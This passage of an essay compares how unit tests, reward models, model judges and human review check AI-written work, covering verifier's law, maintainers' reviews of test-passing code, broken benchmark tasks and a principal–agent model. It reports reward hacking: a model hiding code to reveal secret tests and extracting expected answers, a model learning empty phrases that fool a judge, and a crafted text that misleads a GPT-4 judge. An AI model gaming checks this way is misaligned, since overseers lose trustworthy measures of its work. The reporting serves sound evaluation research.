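where the group is all the answers to one question. If two of eight programs pass their tests, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question. A pass or a fail also gives at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of words long, so training takes many questions and many answers to each.

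In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions at every training step, and a second model graded each answer against an average of 11.5 criteria. That comes to 5,888 judgements per step, which took about a minute. One person spending a minute on each judgement would need 98 hours.

### What each kind of check requires

A *unit test* runs part of a program and compares the result with the correct one. A reward model usually scores an answer in a single pass through a network. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. The table roughly compares the three.

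| Check | Main cost | Usual delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Engineers' time to set up each project | Seconds or minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| Reward model | Human preferences to train it on | Under a second | Answers unlike its training data |
| Model judge | Computation for its reasoning | Seconds or minutes | Superficial features of the answer |
| Human review | Skilled people's time for every answer | Minutes to weeks | Disagreement between reviewers |

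Tests are quick to run but can be slow to set up. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that each software project needs its own environment, with the right version of everything the code depends on. Automated tools successfully build one for only a limited share of projects. Once the environment exists, the same tests can score any number of answers.

Human review takes time for every answer, and collecting enough votes to rank a new language model can take weeks or even months, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). People are also not especially consistent. In figures the paper cites, one person's preference matched the majority's 66 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a judge built on GPT-4.

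A faster check doesn't always make training much faster. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that writing the answers took 91 per cent of training time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model, so even an instant check would have saved at most 9 and 16 per cent. Checking can take a much larger share of the time when a model is the judge. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, grading took about 60 of the 115 seconds in each step, and a lighter grader cut that to 18. *CogEvol* (2026) needed 55 to 81 seconds to score the 64 web pages its models wrote at each step.

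Saving time on checking can change the reward. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a training system that records how long correct programs take on each test. If a new program runs longer than the slowest of these, the system stops the test and gives a reward of zero. A correct but slow program can therefore score no better than a wrong one, even if nobody wanted to penalise slowness.

### Verifier's law

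The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule about checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Many tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Others are the reverse, since anyone can invent a diet in a minute but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. *Verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions:

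1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check is closely correlated with the solution's quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Only the second and third conditions concern the resources needed for evaluation. The fourth is the correlation ρ between proxy and target. A check can meet every condition except the fourth, and training may then produce a system that is very good at passing the check.

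Wei also explains how people can make a task easier to check by working in advance. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes effort, but each check afterwards takes almost no time. The bridge engineers shifted effort in the same way when they ran their simulations before the search began.

The law is more a rule of thumb than a measured relationship, because nobody has defined a unit of verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But Wei also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks that AI could have failed to solve.

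### What the tests miss

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' existing tests, which it didn't see, in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the projects.

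Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. The reviewers estimated that these would still take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. Poor documentation, untidy formatting and missing tests were roughly as common in the changes that passed as in those that failed. Four changes are too few to measure a correlation, but there is no sign here that the changes that passed were better in other respects.

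METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.) Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told who or what wrote them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score fixes for real software problems.

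The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR adjusted the AI results for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

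The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of better work. Still, the result shows how much a score can depend on the check. METR often describes a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

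### Tests written for another purpose

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and experienced engineers then examined separately. The agents, whose findings a researcher reviewed, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of all the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*,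 found that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category that excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular name for a piece of code. Others checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model, with a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and models that had seen the original code could have produced the unstated details.

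OpenAI traces much of the problem to the benchmark's designers taking tests from the projects' own history, which saved writing new ones. The original programmers had written each test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to recognise every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would require far more work, although the tests would take no longer to run.

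A model can sometimes pass even a well-written test without solving the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

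The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The tests ran automatically, but someone still had to find out how the model had passed them.

### Judges that accept empty answers

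Model judges can assess qualities that tests miss, such as clear documentation, but they have their own weaknesses. In the best-known demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, Zheng and colleagues in 2024 submitted one fixed, meaningless text as the answer to all 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with another model's. After a correction for length, the text had a win rate of 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified result from a genuine model.

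Texts that only asked for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the time. The successful one imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread which answers it was comparing. Across ordinary language models, rankings by a GPT-4 judge had a rank correlation of 0.97 with human rankings. That correlation was based on genuine attempts to answer the questions, so it did not measure how well the judge would handle a text designed to fool it.

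Zheng and colleagues tried two simple defences, keeping the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret and filtering out text that looked statistically unusual, but both failed. Later work had more success by retraining judges, though against a simpler kind of empty answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered these empty answers when a training run collapsed. Their model had begun to answer questions with only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", because the judge marked them as correct.

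Researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge model. The retrained judge accepted almost none of ten empty answers, none of which had appeared in its training, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But ten fixed phrases are an easier test than a model that keeps searching for new ones as it trains.

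Zhao and colleagues also found that letting judges reason first or taking a vote among several verdicts did not reliably prevent the problem and sometimes made it worse.

### What slower judgement buys

Slower judgement is usually more accurate on ordinary answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model with 8 billion parameters to compare two answers either by naming the better one in a single token or by reasoning in writing first. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of comparisons, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

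| Way of judging | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning first | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning only when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

Reasoning removed about 30 per cent of the errors but took hundreds of extra tokens. In the third version, the model chooses immediately and reasons only if the probabilities behind that choice show uncertainty. This kept the accuracy and used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens than always reasoning. The saving was 39 per cent on RewardBench, which has many easy cases, and only 6 per cent on the harder JudgeBench. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) proposes a similar method because reasoning judges often reason more than simple cases require.

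Developers can apparently get similar accuracy from a judge by collecting far more labels beforehand or by using more computation for every judgement. A reward model that scores answers without reasoning averaged 83.2 per cent on the same tests, nearly as high as the reasoning version of the same size. Its developers trained it on 20 million labelled comparisons, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues used 20,000.

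A developer with a fixed amount of computation must also decide whether to examine more answers or examine each one more carefully. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) estimates that writing eight answers and checking every step of each with a reasoning model takes about as much computation as writing 64 and judging them directly. By the formula for picking a winner once, ρ · m(n), the careful judge's correlation with true quality would need to be about 1.65 times the quick judge's to make up for having fewer answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that, with a fixed number of answers, comparing them with each other more times steadily improves the choice on mathematics problems.

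More accurate checks can also make training more effective. Zeng and colleagues built a judge that explores a project's code before deciding whether a change is correct. They trained the same coding model with three different rewards. The first column of figures shows each check's accuracy, measured as the percentage chance that it scores a random correct change above a random incorrect one. The other columns show the share of benchmark problems the trained model solved.

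| Reward used in training | Accuracy of check | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Judge that doesn't explore the code | 66.7 | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Judge that explores the code | 81.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Unit tests | – | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The less accurate judge brought no improvement, while the more accurate one brought nearly as much as the tests did. But the tests had an advantage, because tests also decided the final scores. Zeng and colleagues had also trained their judge to predict test results, so it probably misses many of the same faults as the tests. None of these figures measures whether a maintainer would have accepted the work.

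### Rewarding one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. If the worker gets a bonus for the measured task, they may put less effort into the other.

Suppose a programmer normally spends four hours a day making code work, which tests can measure, and four hours making it easy to maintain, which they can't. The employer offers a bonus of b for each hour's worth of progress on the tests. The programmer changes the two amounts of time by x and y hours, to maximise

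b·x − (½x² + ½y² + c·x·y)

The part in brackets is how unpleasant the programmer finds the change. The constant c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two tasks compete. When c is above zero, extra time on one task makes time on the other more tiring. The best choice for the programmer is

x = b / (1 − c²) and y = −c·b / (1 − c²)

With c at 0.5 and a bonus of 1.5, x is 2 and y is −1. The programmer now works nine hours instead of eight, with six on the tests and three on maintainability. Whether this helps the employer depends on the value of the hour lost from maintainability. In the table, an hour of making code work is always worth 3.

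| Value of an hour on maintainability | Day's value without bonus | Day's value with bonus of 1.5 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 48 | 45 | −1.5 |

The last column also counts the programmer's discomfort, for which the employer has to pay in the end. In the bottom row, the employer would do best to discourage work on the tests. In general,

best bonus = (v₁ − c·v₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − c²))

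where v₁ and v₂ are the values of an hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, σ² is the random variation in the measure, and r is how much the programmer dislikes unpredictable pay. (The table assumes that r is zero.) A more precise measure justifies a stronger bonus only if v₁ is greater than c·v₂. Otherwise the employer should offer no bonus, however accurately the tests measure their part of the job.

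Although a neural network isn't paid and doesn't get tired, two qualities can still compete for its limited capacity or for space in an answer. Improving one can also improve the other. Well-organised code is often easier to get right, which would make c negative, and a reward for passing tests would then improve maintainability too. In METR's comparison of five models, the share of AI changes that maintainers accepted rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence. The result is consistent with a reward that improves the measured quality faster, but it doesn't show that the unmeasured ones got worse, and developers may have been rewarding code quality in other ways.

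### Speed or clarity?

Developers may prefer tests because tests run quickly, or because the results are unambiguous and hard to dispute. These properties usually go together, so the popularity of tests can't show which matters more.

*JURY-RL* (2026) is an exception in which the clearer check was slower. It trains a model on mathematics with rewards from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Early training steps took about 300 seconds each, compared with 180 with a model judge. The paper presents the delay as worthwhile because the rewards were more accurate and training was more stable. Speed did not decide the choice, but Lean's checks were both clearer and more accurate than the judge's, so the case doesn't show which of those advantages mattered.

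Ambiguity can itself become a matter of cost. Suppose that one reviewer's score has a correlation of ρ with the average opinion of a large group, and that reviewers differ from that average independently of each other. The average score of k reviewers then has a correlation of

√(kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²))

Four reviewers reach 0.76 and nine reach 0.87 when ρ is 0.5. A developer who rejects human review because reviewers disagree may really object to the cost of asking nine people. Zeng and colleagues can average several runs of their judge for each reward because each run needs only a computer.

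To separate the effects of speed and clarity, researchers could delay test results until they took as long as human review, and see whether developers still trained on them. They could also subsidise human review until it cost developers no more than running tests. If developers then switched to human review, cost would have been the main reason for using tests. If they kept the tests, clarity would be the likelier reason, provided both checks were equally accurate.

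The falling price of model judges is a less controlled version of the same experiment. Judges should replace tests even in projects where the tests already run if cost matters most, but spread mainly to work without usable tests if clarity matters most. Zeng and colleagues intend their judge for projects that lack tests or are hard to set up, and still treat test results as the standard it has to match. They want to avoid the time engineers spend setting up each project, which faster tests would not reduce.
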